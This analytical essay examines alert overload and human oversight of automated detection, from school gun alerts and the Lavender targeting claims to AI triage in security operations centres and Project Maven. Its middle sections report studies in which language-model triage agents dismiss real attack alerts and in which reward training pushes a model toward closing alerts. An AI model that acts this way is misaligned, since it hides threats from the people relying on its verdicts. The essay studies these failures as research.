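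So the review worked, but its result did not reach the person who acted. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. It would also help if a cancellation replaced the original picture and if police checked an alert's status before sending anyone.

The pupils allege in their complaint that the district used the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The cancellation shows that there was a procedure, but it is less clear whether staff knew it, because the inspector general could not verify the training that the district said it had given.

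The complaint also alleges that more than 99% of alerts were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports different figures, which come from the inspector general. Omnilert's own monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed to the schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one initial flag in 2,500 led to such a call. Some of the other flags showed replica weapons or objects that someone needed to inspect, so the software was not always wrong when nobody called the police.

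Omnilert's reviewers saw the image of the crisps before the district did, and forwarded the alert. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. That figure may have influenced them. A reviewer who expects a second check can also reasonably forward a doubtful image, because withholding an alert about a real gun would be far worse than forwarding a false alarm.

### Twenty seconds per target

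In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets for air strikes. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent 20 seconds reviewing each target and had added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said the army had tested a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If their account is right, the check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a civilian man, even if reviewers spent longer on it.

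The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives.

The army's statement describes what analysts are supposed to do, and the officers describe what they say happened, so both accounts could be partly true. The figure of 20 seconds per name is a serious claim, but it comes from one officer. At that rate, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. No one outside the army knows how many names were reviewed that quickly, or what other checks came before a strike. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing logs that show when analysts opened and approved each recommendation, and what else they consulted.

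### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, employment and education. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

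These articles cover most of what a real review needs, but they set no minimum time per alert and no maximum number of alerts per reviewer. An organisation could train its staff well, give them a stop button and still leave them only 48 seconds for each decision. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but would have to prove it.

The Act is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The exception covers many of the uses in which a wrong match does the most harm.

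The two-person rule protects people against false matches but causes more misses. Suppose each reviewer in the invented city confirms 70% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones. One reviewer alone would confirm about 6 wanted people and 50 innocent ones a day. If two reviewers have to agree, and their mistakes are independent, they would confirm about 4 wanted people and 2 or 3 innocent ones. The second reviewer only needs to check the 56 alerts the first one confirmed. This adds less than three hours of work a day, but it raises the team's utilisation from 93% to almost 99%, where waiting times grow steeply.

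The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

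### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He cites evidence that people are bad at the task. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and often cannot tell which is which. He argues that a policy that relies on them therefore gives little protection, but lets a government justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by pointing to the person overseeing it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

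He would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the case and reject it.

The objection, like Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring, is most persuasive when a reviewer has no good way to check the answer. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot check at the time. The Baltimore reviewers, by contrast, needed only two minutes to recognise that there was no gun. Without a duty to review, an organisation could save money by sending officers straight to every alert.

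A duty to check each alert also gives people something to enforce. If the police stop a man because of a false match, he can ask who checked it, when, and on what grounds. If nobody did, his case is much simpler than if he had to prove that the software was defective.

Green does not propose removing people from these decisions, so the disagreement is only about whether an organisation may count human review as a safeguard before showing that it catches errors. I think Green is right that it should show this first, because the test costs little compared with the system. Before launch, an agency can mix known false matches into a trial queue, at the volume it expects and with the staff it will have, and count how many the reviewers reject.

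## Letting software investigate and close alerts

The invented city could buy a second program that checks each of its 4,036 daily alerts and closes those that look harmless, instead of leaving most of them unread. *Automatic closing* means that software dismisses an alert without a person seeing it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from *security operations centres*, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders. A large centre can get tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

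### From alert to verdict

Current systems usually start by merging alerts that report the same thing. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver and Batta, 2024) describes a tool that uses fast search to group similar alerts, because some customers get tens of millions a day. On customers' data, the tool improved the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold.

Software can also combine weak signals about the same person or device. In the system that Canale (2026) tested in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1, and a new signal raises the current risk r to:

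1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A strange login with a weight of 0.5, followed at once by an odd file transfer with a weight of 0.4, brings the risk to 0.7, enough to trigger an alert. The risk halves every six hours, so if the transfer came a day after the login, the total would reach only 0.42, too low to trigger one. Security teams call this general approach risk-based alerting. One centre that adopted it reported 80% fewer alerts, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026).

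The software then fetches context. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first works out which kind of investigation an alert needs. For example, if an account logs in from two places more than 500 miles apart within an impossibly short time, one component looks up the user and the earlier logins. Another combines the findings into a report, and the system passes the alert to a person if any check gives a reason to. The system took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for a single model with the same tools.

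Canale's language model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the employee's role and usual working hours. It outputs a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. The software closes the alert if the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

The right cut-off depends on what mistakes cost, like the threshold for choosing which alerts to review. If C_miss is the cost of missing an attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm, the software should close an alert when the probability of an attack is below:

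t* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The software should close an alert only if the probability that it is a real threat is below a cut-off. Otherwise it should escalate the alert to a person. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at 9.1%.

The formula needs a true probability, but a language model's stated confidence often isn't one. Researchers can check this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The two Gemini models that Canale tested scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better than a constant 50%. A smaller model that Canale had trained on past alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a confidence cut-off had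 no effect.

### Advice, closing and action

An organisation can show the software's verdict to a reviewer as advice, let the software close the alert, or let it take an action such as cutting a laptop off from the network. A reviewer can overrule bad advice, though automation bias makes that less likely. When software wrongly closes an alert, the organisation misses an attacker or a wanted person, and usually nobody finds out. When software wrongly acts, it harms an innocent person, such as an engineer who loses access during an emergency repair. The engineer will complain, so the organisation learns about the mistake quickly. A manager who judges the software by complaints will therefore overlook wrongful closures.

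US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses AI from the data company Palantir to advise investigators on tips from the public, which are much like alerts except that people raise them. According to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses, published in January 2026, the software sorts and summarises the tips to help investigators find urgent ones sooner.

Advice like this can turn into automatic closing without anyone deciding that it should. If investigators get through only the top half of the list, the other tips go unreviewed, just as if the software had closed them.

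Summaries can also make a tip sound more certain than it was. A man might write that he thinks his neighbours may have no papers, and the summary might leave out "thinks" and "may". The investigator could catch this by reading the original, but the summary is supposed to save her that work. The agency could measure both problems by having investigators read a random sample of original tips, including low-ranked ones, before they see the summaries.

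### The case for automatic closing

If the city's new software closes 75% of the 4,036 daily alerts, 1,009 remain. That is the number the reviewers handled before the city expanded, so utilisation returns to 93%. If the software wrongly closes 2% of the 36 correct alerts, it loses 0.72 a day, or about 260 a year.

The overloaded team did much worse than the software. Reviewers who could open only the highest-scoring alerts missed 12 correct ones a day, or nearly 4,400 a year. The software would have to wrongly close a third of the correct alerts to miss as many. In an overloaded programme, the alternative to automatic closing is often no review at all, although critics tend to compare the software with a careful reviewer.

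The software also runs the same checks at any hour. In Canale's tests, each alert took a language model 1 to 6 seconds and cost less than one cent. Closing false alerts raises the share of correct ones in the reviewers' queue from 0.9% to 3.5%, which gives reviewers slightly less reason to expect a false alarm. A program that wrongly closed only 2% of correct alerts would be far more reliable than the radiologists who missed 30% of rare cancers.

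The software can lose so few correct alerts only if it uses information that the match score does not contain, such as whether the wanted man was in prison when the camera filmed the passer-by. If it closed alerts by score alone, it would lose about as many correct ones as the ranked queue did.

The 260 lost alerts are hard to notice. The software closes 3,027 alerts a day and is right 99.98% of the time, so even 1,000 spot checks would probably find no mistake. The software may also keep missing the same people. If it closes a wanted woman's alert because of her glasses, it will probably do so every time, whereas a tired reviewer who misses her on Monday may recognise her on Tuesday.

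The relief also ends if surveillance keeps growing. If the city again doubles both the number of faces it scans and the size of its watchlist, it gets 16,144 alerts a day. If the software closes 75% of them, reviewers still have 4,036 to check and are as overloaded as they were without it. The software would have to close 94% to restore the original load.

The 2% figure is invented. Automatic closing works better than the overloaded queue only if the real figure stays below a third, and several trials give some idea of whether it does.

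### A model in which human review lowers detection

A preprint from September 2026 makes a bolder claim for automation. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, calculate that an organisation can catch fewer attacks when people review more alerts. In their model, three layers of detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the flagged events, and confirm 90% of the attacks they see and 5% of the harmless events. The final rates are:

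detection = 0.984 × [0.90r + (1 − r)]

false alarms acted on = 0.143 × [0.05r + (1 − r)]

When analysts review all the alerts instead of 12% of them, detection falls from 0.971 to 0.885 and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007.

The fall in detection comes from the term (1 − r), which counts every unreviewed attack alert as an attack caught. A reviewer can therefore only lower detection, by rejecting a real attack. This assumption fits a system that acts automatically on every unreviewed alert and whose actions always work. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the result depends on this assumption.

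In Oakland and at U.S. Bank, alerts that nobody reviewed generally led to nothing. If the same is true here, the term (1 − r) drops out of the detection formula, and detection rises from about 0.11 when analysts review 12% of alerts to 0.885 when they review all of them. More generally, if automatic action stops a share u of the unreviewed attacks, the term becomes u(1 − r), and more review raises detection whenever u is below 0.90, the analysts' success rate.

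Even if automatic action always works, the extra detection means acting on many more harmless events. In the model, 2% of events are attacks. Out of 1,000 events, full review catches about 18 attacks and leads to action on 7 harmless events. With 12% review, the organisation catches fewer than two additional attacks but acts on more than 120 harmless events.

The preprint recommends an intermediate amount of review, but its formulas do not support this. Misses and false alarms both change linearly with the amount of review, r, so any fixed weighting of one against the other favours either as little review as possible or as much as possible. The inputs are also only illustrative, and the model picks alerts for review at random, whereas a real team would start with the most suspicious.

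### Software that learned from analysts at Sophos

The best evidence from live use comes from Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' computers. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that scores each alert by how likely an analyst is to open an investigation. The score is based on analysts' recent and long-term decisions on alerts of the same type, or about the same user or machine. For example, if analysts have just found that an intruder controls an account, the next alert on that account gets a high score. If the score is low enough, the software closes the alert before it reaches the queue.

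Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. This rate is normally the share of alerts worth investigating that the software closes. In the development data, analysts had investigated 13.5% of alerts. If the live alerts were similar, the software closed roughly 5,700 that an analyst would have investigated. The number of missed attacks may be lower, because an average investigation contained about five alerts, and the other alerts in the same investigation may have reached an analyst.

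The rate also depends on the analysts' judgement, because Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst declines to investigate it. If analysts habitually overlook some kind of attack, the software learns to overlook it too, and the test counts the closure as correct. The true share of attacks lost could therefore be higher than 1.36%. Still, these are real alerts from paying customers, and a company that trusts its analysts' decisions has good reason to let software copy the routine ones. Two of the three researchers worked for Sophos, which sells the monitoring service.

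### Why language models dismissed real attacks

Language models did much worse in a test from October 2026. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts from a public dataset covering a four-day attack, which had caused 225 of them. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating each alert. The researchers organised its work in five ways, from a single pass to repeated self-checking. The model wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, and the single pass did best.

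Many of the wrong dismissals followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty search may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing, but none of the five methods required it to check this before closing an alert.

Having the model review its own answers made the results worse. With one method it changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, and with another it changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. The model also searched about as much before escalating an alert as before closing one, although an analyst would review only the escalated alerts.

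Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, a system in which one component gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second looks for weaknesses in the proposal, and a third decides. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

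The debate between the components seems to have done little to help find attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering component alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. The other two components mostly prevented false alarms. In the main test, the final decision differed from the proposed verdict 31 times, each time reversing a mistaken escalation.

The 3.1% is also less impressive than it looks. Two types of alert, both for web server errors, made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple rule that escalated these two types and closed everything else would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known to choose this rule in advance, and such errors are often harmless on a real web server, but the dataset evidently suits simple rules. Plain counting also beat a language model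 in Mayoral-Vilches's ranking test, which used alerts from the same collection of recorded attacks.

The test contained only five alerts from other stages of the attack, and AIDA missed four of them. It did better on a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, missing one of 20 attack alerts. The result also depends heavily on the language model. With a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same design missed 91% of the attack alerts in the subset, while another small model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1. Newer models might do better, but an organisation would have to test them on its own alerts.

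### Human review compared with automatic containment

Canale's November 2026 preprint compares human review with automatic action. Canale used real language models but simulated the company, its 200 employees, the attacks and the reviewers. The simulation ran for two days, the first 12 hours of which did not count, and the company suffered 73 attacks. The table shows how many were contained, meaning that a person or the software isolated the affected account or machine.

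| | A person reviews every alert | Software contains automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The software also took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless users. Raising its confidence threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.95 still left 1.3 actions a day against harmless users.

The software had a faster median time, but that median covers only the 17 attacks it contained. Human review contained 15 more attacks and required about 105 more reviews over the day and a half that counted, or seven for each extra attack. The extra reviews are well worth doing if each takes a few minutes.

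In a real company, where attacks are rarer than the simulation's roughly 49 a day, containing each extra attack would take far more reviews. Canale gave the simulated reviewers a realistic delay but describes no error rate for them. If they had missed 30% of the attacks, they would have contained about 22, still more than the software.

The software contained fewer attacks partly because the language model closed real alerts. In a related test, the earlier stages of the system detected 39 of the 73 attacks. The language model then removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the detected attacks (31% to 44%), depending on the model and version used. That range is close to the one-third at which the invented city would do no better than with its overloaded queue.

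Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending one to a person. For a real attack, the reward was −1 for closing the alert and 0.5 for sending it to a person. If the probability of an attack is p, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it on, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. By the cost formula, that cut-off suits an organisation for which a miss costs only one and a half times as much as a false alarm.

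After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about types of attack it had not been trained on, compared with 36% before. The rewards may explain the increase, but Canale did not prove that they do. Making the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack five times as large helped in one run but not in another.

Canale got much better results by deciding in advance which alerts the model could close. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of how the model classified them. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and missed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it missed four attacks.

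These rules help only with attacks that the earlier stages detect. Canale had tuned those stages on certain types of attack. The system detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types and 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

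## Choosing between more staff, less surveillance and more software

The invented city gets 4,036 alerts a day and has time to review 1,080. It could buy software that closes most of the alerts, hire more reviewers, cut back its cameras or watchlist, keep data for a shorter time, or leave the excess alerts unread.

### The city's five options

The table uses the earlier figures of $2 for a human review and 11 cents for an automated one. The times are rough estimates.

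| Option | Extra cost a year | Time to take effect | Undoing it | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough reviewers | About $2.2 million | Months | Slow, because people lose their jobs | People whom a reviewer misjudges |
| Cut cameras or watchlist | None, and some savings | Days | Easy | Victims of people the city no longer looks for |
| Keep data for less time | Very little | Weeks | Impossible for deleted data | Victims whose cases depend on old records |
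| Leave alerts unread | None | Immediate | Easy, though old alerts lose their value | Victims of people whose alerts nobody opens |
| Buy software | About $160,000, plus the licence | Weeks or months | Harder the longer the city uses it | Victims of people whose alerts the software wrongly closes |

To review everything, the city would need 36 reviewers at work each day instead of nine, and so would have to employ about 51 people instead of 13. It may struggle to keep them. *The Human Ceiling*, Russell's white paper for the video-software company Ambient AI, cites official figures for American security guards. About 1.26 million people do the job, at a median wage of $18.46 an hour, and employers have about 162,300 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave.

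Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 full-time employees. At the median wage, that costs about $161,000 a year before benefits. The city of Wylie, Texas, paid about $27,000 a year for six plate-reading cameras, according to CBS News' *Wylie to remove Flock license plate reader cameras*. At that price, the wages for one post would pay for about 36 cameras, each of which could raise alerts.

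Some organisations hire more staff anyway. Russell describes a city that expanded from 14 cameras to 146 and then cut the number of cameras per operator from 73 to 33. If those ratios cover all 146 cameras, the number of operators on duty rose from two to four or five. Russell also cites research in which cameras reduced crime when people actively watched them but had little effect when they only recorded. This evidence favours hiring, although the company citing it sells the alternative.

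Going back to the original cameras and watchlist would end the overload, but reviewers would then see only 9 correct alerts a day instead of 24. Removing only the less serious cases from the watchlist works better. Suppose half of the 20,000 people on it are wanted for minor offences. The overloaded team misses a third of all correct alerts, so it sees 12 of the 18 a day that concern serious offences. If the city removes everyone wanted for a minor offence, it gets 2,018 alerts a day, and the same team sees 16 of those 18. The city could get a similar result by reviewing serious cases first, but removing the minor cases also prevents anyone from being falsely matched to them.

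Computer security teams make such cuts too. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals that ViB carried out for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for investigating alerts. Of those surveyed, 40% said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they could not investigate the resulting alerts. The figure combines both groups, so it does not show how many had actually disabled rules.

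Keeping data for less time hardly reduces the reviewers' work. The software compares each face with the watchlist as the person walks past, so the city gets 4,036 alerts whether it stores the video for a month or a day. Shorter storage mainly limits later searches and leaves software with less past behaviour to compare people with. It can also hide a backlog, because if unread alerts expire after a week, the queue stops growing even though reviewers are checking no more alerts than before.

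Leaving alerts unread is defensible if the city ranks them well, checks a sample of the low-ranked ones and tells the public. Oakland's police, unlike U.S. Bank, were open about leaving alerts unread.

### Why software usually wins

Cost is the best-documented reason for choosing software, which can check each additional alert cheaply. Many of the people who do the work also prefer software. Vectra AI, which sells products for detecting intruders, surveyed 1,450 security professionals. According to the Dutch technology site Techzine, 55% said more effective tools were the better way to ease the workload, while 36% favored hiring more analysts.

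Budget rules may push in the same direction. A grant or an equipment budget can pay for a system once, while a new employee needs a salary every year. This explanation is an inference. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 41% of firms in a survey of bank surveillance called budget and staffing limits a highly significant problem, but the figure does not separate money for software from money for people. Better evidence would be a grant whose conditions exclude salaries, or a council that refused to fund reviewers and bought software in the same year.

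Blame probably matters as well, since a missed attack makes headlines and a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes. In the Vectra survey, 59% of respondents felt that suppliers flood them with pointless alerts to avoid responsibility for breaches. This shows what customers believe, and suppliers may have better reasons for a low threshold. Fear of blame would explain why organisations hesitate to narrow their surveillance. Why they would choose software over staff is less clear, because a manager who fears missing an attack should also fear a program that closes alerts that nobody has seen. Perhaps managers want to be able to tell an inquiry that something examined every alert, but that is also an inference. In the bank survey, only 7% of respondents rated regulatory pressure as highly significant, which suggests that the regulator is not their main worry.

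The people who buy security tools are often not the people who use them. In the Vectra survey, 73% of respondents wanted other teams to consult them before investing, and 61% said organisations often buy tools to tick a box for compliance. A tool bought for that reason can satisfy an auditor without reducing the number of alerts waiting for review.

Automation also comes bundled with other products. Techzine points out that modern security tools have AI assistance built in, so a company that replaces an old tool gets the AI with it. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

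Once an organisation relies on such a product, leaving becomes difficult. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 and had to replace the company's language models, which Maven used. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, because connecting anything to classified systems takes a lot of work. This is direct evidence that switching is difficult, but the setting is unusually demanding, and a town that leases a few cameras can leave much more easily.

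### A dashboard that counts spare cameras

Software suppliers can profit when customers use their savings to expand. GC Surge's *Analytics Dashboard Overview* describes a dashboard for security companies that monitor cameras at many sites. An AI filter removes alarms before they reach an operator. The dashboard shows the hours and money this saves, the "potential capacity" (how many more cameras the team could handle without more staff) and the "potential revenue" those cameras could earn.

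Suppose a company monitors 100 cameras, each raising 20 alarms a day, and each alarm takes 3 minutes to handle. That is 6,000 minutes of work a day, which is all the time the staff have. If the filter removes 75% of the alarms, the rest take 1,500 minutes, leaving 4,500 free. Each new camera would add only 15 minutes of work a day after filtering, so the dashboard would show room for 300 more and, at $30 a month per camera, $9,000 in potential monthly revenue. If the company signs up all 300, its staff will be as busy as before, with four times as many cameras to monitor, as the law of stretched systems predicts.

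The dashboard calculates hours saved by multiplying the number of filtered alarms by the average handling time, so a real break-in that the filter wrongly removes counts as 3 minutes saved. GC Surge does warn customers that the filter rate measures volume, not accuracy, and that a camera with 99% of its alarms filtered may be missing real intrusions. It advises them to check operators' verdicts and suggests using the charts to justify more staff at busy hours.

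The supplier expects customers to want to add cameras and has put the expected income on the screen that managers use to judge the filter, but this doesn't show how many customers add them. A police force earns nothing per camera, so it would need another motive to expand, such as pressure to solve more crimes.

### How soon the old workload comes back

Let V be the number of alerts a day before the city buys the software, a the share that the software removes, and g the yearly growth in alerts. Just after the purchase, reviewers get (1 − a)V alerts a day. After t years they get (1 − a)V(1 + g)^t. The old workload is back when this equals V, so (1 + g)^t = 1/(1 − a), and taking logarithms gives:

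t = ln(1/(1 − a)) / ln(1 + g)

If the software removes 75% of alerts and volume grows by 40% a year, t is 1.386/0.336, or about 4.1 years.

| Share removed | Growth 10% a year | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 years | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 14.5 years | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 24.2 years | 12.6 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 48.3 years | 25.3 | 13.7 | 6.6 |

Growth of 40% a year in alerts is less extreme than it sounds, because it takes only about 18% annual growth in both the number of faces and the length of the watchlist. Oakland's alerts grew much faster than 40%, but its cameras were new and the pace is unlikely to last.

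Hiring makes the relief last longer. If the city also increases its review staff by a fraction h each year, the denominator becomes ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]. If staff grow by 10% a year, the relief lasts 5.7 years instead of 4.1. If staff grow as fast as alerts, the workload per reviewer never returns to its old level.

The city could also buy a second filter once growth in alerts has cancelled the effect of the first. To gain another 4.1 years, the second filter would have to remove 75% of the alerts that the first lets through, so together they would have to remove about 94% of all alerts. Each time growth cancels a filter's effect, the reviewers are as busy as they were at the start, but they see only a quarter of all alerts the first time and a sixteenth the second. After ten years of 40% annual growth, the share of all alerts that a team of constant size could review would fall to about 3.5%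 of its starting value, however many filters the city had bought.

The formula assumes that the software keeps removing the same share of alerts, which may not hold. In *How to Use AI Responsibly to Prevent SOC Analyst Burnout*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, Motorola Solutions product director Will MacDonald recommends AI for sorting alerts from cameras and sensors. But he acknowledges that if the AI passes on every alert it is unsure about, it recreates the noise it was supposed to remove. New kinds of camera or sensor would make it unsure more often.

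MacDonald also writes that "there will only ever be more alert-generating devices". That belief suits a company that sells them, but growth can stop. A railway with a fixed number of stations may eventually have all the cameras it wants. If the growth rate g falls to zero, the relief is permanent.

### What the suppliers' surveys found

Vectra's survey provides some evidence that g can be negative, which counts partly against the idea that alerts keep outpacing the people who check them. The average number of alerts respondents received each day fell 22%, from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. Yet 63% of alerts still went unaddressed, and teams spent an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage.

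A fall in alerts with no fall in triage hours has several possible explanations. Teams may have spent longer on each alert or reviewed a larger share of them, in which case reviewers kept some of the benefit of fewer alerts and the law of stretched systems did not hold. Better filtering may also have removed alerts before anyone counted them, which would fit the claim that organisations respond with more automation. The averages do not show which of these happened, and the two years' respondents may have worked for different kinds of organisation.

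About 95% of these teams already used AI agents or assistants to some extent, but on average the AI handled only 17% of the workload, and 51% of respondents said their tools increased their work. Still, 87% planned to use more AI tools the following year, so disappointment with software does not seem to lead many buyers to return to hiring.

Banks that monitor their employees' messages for misconduct have seen even less relief. The research firm 1LoD surveyed senior surveillance and compliance staff for Shield, which sells such monitoring software. Bacudo reports that more than 90% of the institutions still had heavy alert volumes, despite rising spending on AI. False positives remained the biggest challenge, with no meaningful improvement since 1LoD's 2024 survey.

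In the same research, Shield's own figures show its software cutting alert noise to about a third of what older systems produce. Both results could be true if few banks have installed such software, or if those that did then monitored more channels. Shield blames old systems and scattered data. A survey that tracked each bank's message volume as well as its alerts could show which explanation is right.

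All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured, so they benefit if it looks severe. Prophet's respondents left 28% of alerts uninvestigated and Vectra's left 63%, perhaps because the surveys counted different things as an alert. The surveys are better evidence that a backlog is common than of how large it is.

### MI5's unread intercepts

British intelligence officials described the same gap at MI5, the domestic security service, in a classified draft report dated 12 February 2010. The Intercept (2016) published the report, which was among the documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency. The report warned that MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully", which created a risk that it would fail to find potentially life-saving intelligence it already held.

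A second report the next month blamed "a lack of staff and tools". Outside the highest-priority investigations, officers received unfiltered data and often did not assess it fully because that would have taken too long.

The most specific figure comes from a 2009 study of PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people named in warrants. In six months it collected more than 5 million communications, and nobody viewed 97% of them. The remaining 3% was roughly 150,000 communications, or about 800 a day. The study describes this as worrying because a minister had approved a warrant for every target, so the programme was already supposed to be narrow.

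An unviewed message may not be a missed clue, because internet traffic includes much that no investigator would want to read, and an officer may need only a few calls out of thousands. The officials also had a reason to stress the shortage, because they wrote the February draft to brief the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, which influence budgets. According to the BBC's *'Leaked report' reveals mass data fears*, the draft came to light while Parliament was debating a bill to expand surveillance powers, and opponents used it to argue against collecting more data.

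The Intercept also reports that in March 2011 GCHQ, Britain's electronic eavesdropping agency, sought £20.8 million for better analytics and to maintain its bulk storage. It wanted the money to meet growing demand for MILKWHITE, a separate programme that gave police and tax officials access to data about people's online activity. The request fits the expected pattern of buying tools and keeping the data, but it does not show that MI5 chose software over staff, because it concerned a different programme and does not rule out hiring elsewhere.

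### Project Maven

The US military was more open about choosing software. It had more drone cameras over Iraq and Afghanistan than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he asked the team to turn the department's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence "at speed". The team's first job was to provide software that would detect objects in drone video and raise alerts, partly to reduce the workload of the people watching it.

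An official Department of Defense account that year described a workforce "increasingly overwhelmed by incoming data", including millions of hours of video. The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told a conference that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). This is the clearest case of an organisation that had too few reviewers, considered hiring more and chose software instead.

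Maven has since grown beyond drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became its main contractor. The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. It marks possible targets, suggests which weapon to use, and lets a user order the strike.

The best-known claim about staffing comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Her team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise. The comparison is about output, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many wrong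 targets as 2,000. The exercises also used practice targets, with no enemy trying to deceive the cell.

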